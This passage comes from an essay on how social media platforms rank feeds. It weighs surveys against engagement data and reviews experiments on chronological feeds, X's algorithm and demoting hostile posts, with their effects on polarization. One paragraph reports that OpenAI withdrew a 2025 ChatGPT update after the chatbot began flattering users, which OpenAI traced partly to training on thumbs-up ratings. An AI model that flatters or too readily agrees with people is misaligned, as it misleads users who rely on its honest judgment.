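Two of the 20 wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up with a feed close to the engagement ranking. So even a sincere and settled preference may not get people the feed they want if they can't recognise what belongs in it. If a platform had asked these two about each post, it would have learned what attracted them, much as it would from their clicks.

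### What is wrong with asking

People's answers have served as the standard so far, but they aren't fully reliable either. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often get quite different results when they ask users whether a post angers them than when they ask whether it would anger others. The same is true when they ask whether users like a post rather than whether it is good for the world.

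Rating scales also cause problems. Platform staff said it is hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it hardly separates somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube once addressed this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

Because wording matters so much, a company can look for the question that produces the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Facebook may have had a good motive, but the result was partly its own judgment presented as its users' judgment.

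Respondents may also give answers that make them look good. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this by not labelling the posts as high or low quality, and by having people design a feed for someone else. Allcott and colleagues measured willingness to pay, and found that participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep their limit-setting tool for three more weeks. This is more convincing evidence of what people want than their stated wishes alone, but no platform can measure willingness to pay for every post.

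One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means that its predictions account for only about 4% of the variation between answers. The same model may also predict answers well for content about cats but badly for content about politics.

A weak prediction can still be useful when there are many posts to choose from. Suppose a platform has 1,000 candidate posts and shows the 100 with the best predicted survey answers. If everything follows a bell curve, those 100 would get real answers about 0.35 standard deviations (SD) better than the average candidate. That is about a fifth of the 1.75 SD gain from perfect predictions. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

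One clear advantage of surveys is that a platform can send them to a random sample of users, whereas a small group of heavy users produces most clicks and likes. Some people won't answer, so the respondents are never quite a random sample, but they should still represent the whole user base better than engagement data does.

Explicit ratings can mislead too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check, and it notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Early tests with users had also looked positive.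 A thumbs-up on an answer or an upvote on a post is a deliberate judgment, unlike a few seconds of lingering, but people give it straight after reading, when flattery still feels good and they haven't yet acted on bad advice.

### Using each signal to check the other

Platforms have plenty of data on behaviour, but it is ambiguous. Survey answers are more direct evidence of what users want, but there are far fewer of them. The simplest way to combine the two is to add predicted survey answers to the value function, as many platforms do. A more careful way is to use the answers to find out which behaviours reliably indicate what users want. In this invented example, a platform asks viewers of two kinds of video whether they want more like the one they just saw.

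| | Want more, among those who finished | Want more, among those who left early |
|---|---|---|
| Science videos | 80% | 40% |
| Celebrity gossip | 45% | 45% |

Finishing a science video is good evidence that someone wants more science, but finishing a gossip video is no evidence either way about whether they want more gossip. A platform that gives watch time the same weight everywhere would treat both as requests for more. With the data in this table, a platform could instead use its millions of viewing records for science and ignore watch time for gossip. Milli and colleagues describe a similar, earlier method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with, and helps predict, what users say they want.

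Any faults in the survey also affect the method's results. The method also uses averages, so a viewer who loves gossip and doesn't regret watching it would be shown less of it because other people do regret it. To make a separate table for each user, a platform would need users to answer far more questions than they do now.

Another method, from Agarwal and colleagues (2024), uses the timing of return visits to infer which content was worth seeing, without asking users. It assumes that the pull of a tempting video fades quickly, while the value of a worthwhile one lasts and brings people back later. The method's weakness is that unwanted use can also have lasting effects, through habit. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, three weeks of lower use still had an effect six weeks later.

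Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some checks that need little new data. For example, a platform can ask people to rate their whole visit and compare the ratings with how long they stayed. In the model, among very long visits, ratings rise with length if q is larger than p, because interest is then the usual reason people stay. If p is larger, ratings fall with length.

It can also count the people who stay away. Suppose that v is 2 and q is 0.8, as before, and that half of 100 people have a W of 1 while the other half have better things to do and so have a W of 1.5. When p is zero, everyone visits and sees five items, 500 in total. If the platform raises p to 0.8, the busier half stop coming and the rest see nine items each, 450 in total. A team that measured only the length of visits would see an 80% increase in the average and might call it a success, even though the total number of items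 seen has fallen by 10% and half the users have left.

Design changes can be informative too. If autoplay makes people watch much more gossip but only a little more science, gossip is probably more moreish. A platform can also replace some posts with a suggestion to take a break, which has no value in itself but doesn't tempt anyone to keep scrolling. Suppose one item in ten becomes a break that takes as long as a post. Where p was 0.8, the average visit shortens from 9 items to 8.1, and the user's utility rises from 1 to 1.9. Where p was zero, the same breaks lower her utility from 5 to 4.4, because they only interrupt her.

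A platform should therefore expect breaks to help on some feeds and annoy people on others. It can learn which kind of feed it has by measuring how many people leave when a break appears. On a real feed, users may also learn to swipe breaks away without thinking, so staying after a break would no longer be a sign that they had decided to stay.

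## What happens when the ranking is changed

Researchers study how a different ranking would affect people by randomly assigning them to different feeds and comparing what each group sees, thinks and does. Viewing records and surveys can show which posts people want, but not these effects. Most of the experiments concern American politics, because critics have long suspected that engagement ranking turns political opponents against each other.

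The usual measure is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. People rate each side on a thermometer scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50 degrees.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

From late September to late December 2020, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left others on the normal one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Andrew Guess, a lead researcher on the study, works.

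Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological feed cut average time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Participants spent some of the saved time on other apps. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) reports increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube.

The content of the feeds also changed. These figures come from the research team's own summary, the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

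| Content | Average share on Facebook | Change with chronological feed | Average share on Instagram | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative. In absolute terms, untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6% of a Facebook feed to about 4.4%, or roughly two more posts in every hundred. Facebook's chronological feed had less uncivil content than the normal one but more from untrustworthy sources. That makes sense if the normal ranking promoted posts that drew comments, and therefore quarrels, while demoting sources with bad records.

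None of this detectably changed attitudes. After three months, the two groups had similar levels of polarization and political knowledge. Two related experiments on Facebook also had no detectable effect on polarization. One removed all reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and reduced participants' knowledge of the news. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

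Meta helped design these studies, but the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the research rigorous, though he said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected its independence.

### The normal feed wasn't normal

Facebook was also changing the feed that the researchers used for comparison. Around the election it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to make unreliable news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimate in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period.

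If the measures caused that whole drop, Facebook's usual ranking would have shown about 1.3 times as much untrustworthy content as the emergency version. The chronological feed would then have contained about 28% more of it than the usual ranking, instead of 69% more. This correction is probably too large, because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day. Bagchi and colleagues also judged news sites by outside ratings, while Guess's team counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them.

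The correction still matters for anyone who cites the experiment as proof that algorithms protect people from misinformation, because the experiment compared a newest-first feed with a ranking that Facebook was actively cleaning up. Some employees have said that Facebook later dropped the emergency measures for the sake of growth, so the users they protected in November 2020 may not have had the same protection a year later.

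### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Removing an algorithm may not undo what it has already done, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning it off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of the 4,965 people who finished had been using For You, the default, and 24% had been using Following.

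The table shows the effect of each switch, in standard deviations (SD), relative to people who did not switch. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative or pro-Kremlin views, or more polarization.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
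| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off are. A small sample can't explain the difference, because about three times as many people started on For You as on Following.

An effect of 0.11 standard deviations is small but visible. If views follow a bell curve, then about 53 times in 100 a random person who moved to For You would have more conservative priorities than a random one who stayed on Following. On the simplest question, 25.2% of those who moved thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.

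The shift matches what the algorithm showed people. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts from both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of Following and 17.1% of For You, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. So X amplified both sides, but the right more. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% in Following to 11.3% in For You, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Even in Democrats' feeds, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%.

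The experiment can't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months by then, but his ownership is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before he bought it. Conservative activists may have written posts that got more reactions, in which case a ranking that took no account of politics would still have favoured them.

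### Why turning it off did so little

People on For You found new accounts to follow. Among those who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on Following. Gauthier and colleagues then compared the two groups' chronological feeds. After adjusting for how much people used X, they found about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on For You.

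If these people went back to Following, they would still see the activists they had found. Someone who has used For You for years probably found many of the accounts they follow through its suggestions, so their chronological feed already reflects the algorithm. This would also help explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers only turned the algorithm off.

Another possible explanation is that the people who choose the chronological feed differ from those who don't. On X, users who choose it are slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other and got similar results. But people who choose the chronological feed may also care more about controlling what they read, and a survey of age and education wouldn't measure that. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents,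 with Democrats' views hardly changing, though the sample was too small to be sure.

### Moving hostile posts down

Switching to a chronological feed changes several things at once, including who appears, how old the posts are and how many are about politics. A more precise test changes the ranking of only one kind of post. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran such a test without X's help. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the For You feed before participants saw it.

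A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6% of what people saw at first. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, for a week. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it.

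People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first group and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees for the second. While scrolling, the first group also felt less angry and less sad, and the second group felt angrier and sadder. The final survey, a day after the experiment ended, found no significant effect on emotions, so the emotional effects were probably short-lived.

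Larger changes in exposure didn't clearly produce larger effects. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. Adding a few hostile posts may affect people as much as removing many, or the estimates may be too rough to tell.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and concluded that any effect would probably be small, but the evidence for that conclusion is weak. People shown more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. The experiment was too small to confirm or rule out a real doubling of reshares, which would matter a great deal to a platform.

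### Five rankings for six months

Some of these doubts call for a larger and longer test. In Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 9,386 people used a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Each person had either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives:

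- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same but also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative view.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
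- The last added news on subjects the user already followed, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. The largest estimated reductions came from the ranking that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that also moved insults down (0.042 SD). The estimates for the other three were also reductions but weren't statistically significant, and the study couldn't establish that any ranking was better than another.

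Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. They compare this with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, which measures only the change in warmth towards the other party. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

The result could also be partly luck. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings did anything and the outcomes were unrelated, ten tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. All five rankings had effects in the same direction, and people also became slightly more trusting of others in general, which is reassuring. But the researchers found no change in empathy towards opponents or in support for political violence.

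Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Nobody knows why X was different. The rise suggests that X's ranking wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, so a platform may sometimes be able to reduce polarization without losing use.

People's reported experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may simply be "kind of a downer". Those two rankings also added posts from accounts people didn't follow, sometimes in place of posts from accounts they did. Adding news reduced polarization but worsened people's experience, so a platform that chose rankings by how much users liked them might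 have rejected one of the two that worked best.

### Hiding toxic posts altogether

Other researchers have removed unpleasant posts instead of moving them. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used an extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media*, a 2025 ProMarket article by one of the researchers, reports that 742 people installed the extension and defines toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile.

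People with the cleaner feeds spent less time on these sites, saw fewer advertisements and used other social media more. A separate survey experiment suggests that this is partly because toxic posts make people curious. Like clickbait, they can attract attention because they are unpleasant or unresolved. Platforms that tested demoting clickbait also lost a little engagement at first, but regained it within months. The six-week experiment with cleaner feeds was too short to show whether the same would happen with toxic posts.

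People who saw less toxicity also wrote less toxic posts. This benefits everyone who reads those posts, but it doesn't appear in any measure of the participants' own satisfaction.

In a follow-up study, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), 664 people used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer, some with toxic posts hidden. After six weeks, the people whose toxic posts were hidden felt lonelier and had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect, so the harm didn't come from having a shorter feed.

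The researchers think that some toxic posts keep people in touch. If a cousin writes a rude post, you still learn what they are angry about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where they mostly read posts by strangers. The researchers suggest putting a warning on toxic posts instead of hiding them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers.

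The share of people in the study with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If symptoms followed a bell curve and everyone got worse by 0.15 SD, the share above any single cutoff could rise by at most 6 points. Real symptom scores don't follow a bell curve, and the count includes anyone who crossed the cutoff on either of two questionnaires. Still, the harm may have fallen mostly on a minority, or chance may have made it look bigger than it is. Stray's larger experiment found no effect on well-being, although one of its rankings moved toxic posts down. If a cousin's post is moved down, people can at least still see it if they keep scrolling.

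### Accurate beliefs and unreliable posts

A ranking might change people's beliefs as well as their feelings about opponents. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment on beliefs by researchers in Copenhagen, Dresden and Berlin. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading a feed of three posts.

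The researchers picked the posts for each feed differently. Some people got random posts, some got the posts with the most votes of any kind, and some got posts that their own political side had approved. Others got posts that both sides had approved, a simple form of bridging. The last group got posts that the researchers expected to make the group's judgments more accurate, a method they call intelligence-based ranking.

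Feeds of posts approved by the reader's own side left people more polarized and less accurate than any other feed, but people rated those feeds more insightful. Bridging-based ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking made factual judgments more accurate than random or engagement-based feeds did.

This is good evidence that people can't always tell which feed is informing them, which counts against relying on satisfaction surveys alone. It is weaker evidence about real feeds, which people scroll for months, because participants saw only three posts and gave their new answers straight away. A working platform would also struggle to copy the intelligence-based ranking. It could check whether a post improves forecasts only after the event, when the post is old, and some questions about religion have no answer to check against.

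Li and Gao used a simulation instead of volunteers to study how the ranking formula affects misinformation. They rebuilt the ranking that Twitter published in 2023 and fitted the simulation to about 40 million posts about the 2024 election. They labelled a post as low-credibility if it linked to sites on a list of unreliable sources. Only 2.2% of the posts could be labelled as low-credibility or not from their links, so the study provides little evidence about false claims posted without links.

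Low-credibility posts got a smaller share of their engagement from replies: 33%, compared with 46% for posts that linked to mainstream news and drew the same total engagement. In a weighted sum, likes and reposts can make up for the missing replies. Li and Gao propose a gate that cuts a post's score unless the platform also expects enough replies and quotes:

gated score = weighted sum × 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − θ)/s))

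Here r is the part of the weighted sum that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate closes. This invented example uses the 2023 weights of 13.5 for replies, 1 for reposts and 0.5 for likes. There are no quotes, θ is 0.04 and s is 0.01.

| | Discussed post | Quickly liked post |
|---|---|---|
| P(reply) | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| P(repost) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| P(like) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
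| Weighted sum | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| Gate multiplies by | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| **Gated score** | **0.091** | **0.008** |

The second post ranks higher under the ordinary formula but gets almost no exposure under the gate. In the simulation, gates moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing mainstream news exposure or total engagement. Changing only the weights had little effect and sometimes made things worse.

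Among the labelled original posts in the data, low-credibility ones got about a third as many views each as mainstream ones. Li and Gao claim that low-credibility posts got more views than they would have under a rule that required replies, not that X shows people more misinformation than news. The size of the amplification therefore depends on the baseline here too.

The gate also counts a reply as a sign of thought. Facebook made a similar assumption in 2018 when it gave comments up to 30 points, and publishers found that angry arguments earned plenty of points. The simulated users don't adapt, but real publishers of false stories would soon learn to end each post with a question to attract replies.

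### Why the experiments disagree

Neither the experiments on Facebook and Instagram nor the one that switched X's whole algorithm on or off found an effect on polarization. Piccardi's and Stray's experiments did, most likely because they changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, along with more politics and more unreliable sources, and these effects may cancel out. Piccardi's extension targeted only posts likely to turn people against the other party.

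The results are also less contradictory than they look. With 23,000 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison in the Facebook experiment has a margin of error of about 0.026 SD, almost as large as the 0.027 SD effect in Stray's experiment. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin, and weighting the sample to resemble all users would widen it. Either way, an experiment of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Stray found.

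The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Most people have felt roughly the same way about the two parties for years, and seven weeks on another feed won't usually change that. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that opinions about current events may be easier to shift. The X experiment found effects on those opinions and on policy priorities but not on feelings about the parties, so a study that measured only polarization would have found no political effect.

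Most extensions worked only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. If someone does a quarter of their scrolling on a computer, the extension changes only a quarter of what they see. If effects grow in proportion, changing the whole feed would have four times the effect. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect from a ranking that also covered phones. But nobody has shown that effects grow in proportion, and in Piccardi's experiment a large change in exposure had about the same effect as a much smaller one.

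An experiment's length could affect the results in either direction. People may react strongly to a new feed and then get used to it, or a ranking may work slowly, by changing whom they follow. Stray's six-month experiment should be long enough for the novelty to wear off, though many participants joined late or dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, and the last survey received 3,739 responses.

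### When everybody's feed changes

Each of these field experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. The participants' friends kept their old feeds and continued to share posts from them, so, as Iyer notes, someone with a chronological feed could still see posts that an algorithm had first shown to a friend. No politician or publisher would change what they write for such a small part of the audience. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2020 experiments.

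Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in a feed are hostile, and a new ranking cuts that to 5. An experiment would measure that drop. If the platform then gave everyone the new ranking, hostile posts would reach fewer people, and their writers might produce 30% fewer of them. The number in every 100 would then fall from 5 to about 3.5, a further drop that the experiment would have missed.

Stray and colleagues expect this kind of extra benefit, and some evidence supports it, since people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote fewer. But writers can also adapt to a ranking without becoming nicer. A politician who learns that a language model rewards compassion can add a kind sentence to the same attack. When Facebook began to reward comments, some parties responded with more negative posts. So changing the ranking for everyone may not have a larger effect than the experiment did, or even an effect in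 the same direction.

In the experiment, when only some sites hid toxic posts, people spent more time on others. If every large platform hid them, people would have fewer places to go, so each platform might lose less of their time than the experiment suggests. A platform that acts alone is in a worse position because its users can go elsewhere.

### What a small average can mean

Stray's effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny for any one person. If polarization follows a bell curve, a random person with one of the new rankings would be less polarized than a random person without one about 50.8% of the time.

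Small shifts can still matter in large populations. If the most polarized 5% of 100 million users count as extreme, that group has 5 million people. Lowering everyone's polarization by 0.027 SD, a change most users wouldn't notice, would move about 270,000 people out of it.

But this calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, and an average can't show whether they do. An average narrowing of 1.5 degrees in the gap between the parties could mean 1.5 degrees for everybody, or 30 degrees for one person in twenty and none for the rest. The most hostile people might not move, in which case the extreme group would stay the same size. Researchers would need to study that group directly to find out, and even a sample of 9,386 people includes few of them.

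The usual comparison with historical growth in polarization can also mislead. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues equate their result with undoing two and a half years of growth. The arithmetic is correct, but if the ranking lowers polarization only once and the other causes continue, polarization will return to its earlier level after two and a half years. In its post, the team calls the effects of a ranking change permanent and "potentially compounding". The effects may well last as long as the ranking does, but the experiment didn't test whether they build up.

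These results also don't show that a feed has changed an election. On X, turning the algorithm on raised by 5.5 percentage points the share of people who thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, but it didn't change which party people said they supported. That result comes from people who had chosen the chronological feed. Three-quarters of the participants were using For You before the study began, and the experiment can't show what their views would be if they had never used it.

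In Stray's experiment, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, but people's experiences got worse by 0.038 SD. Anyone who says the first effect matters because it is multiplied across millions of users has to count the second in the same way. They then have to argue that less hostility between parties is worth a slightly less pleasant feed.
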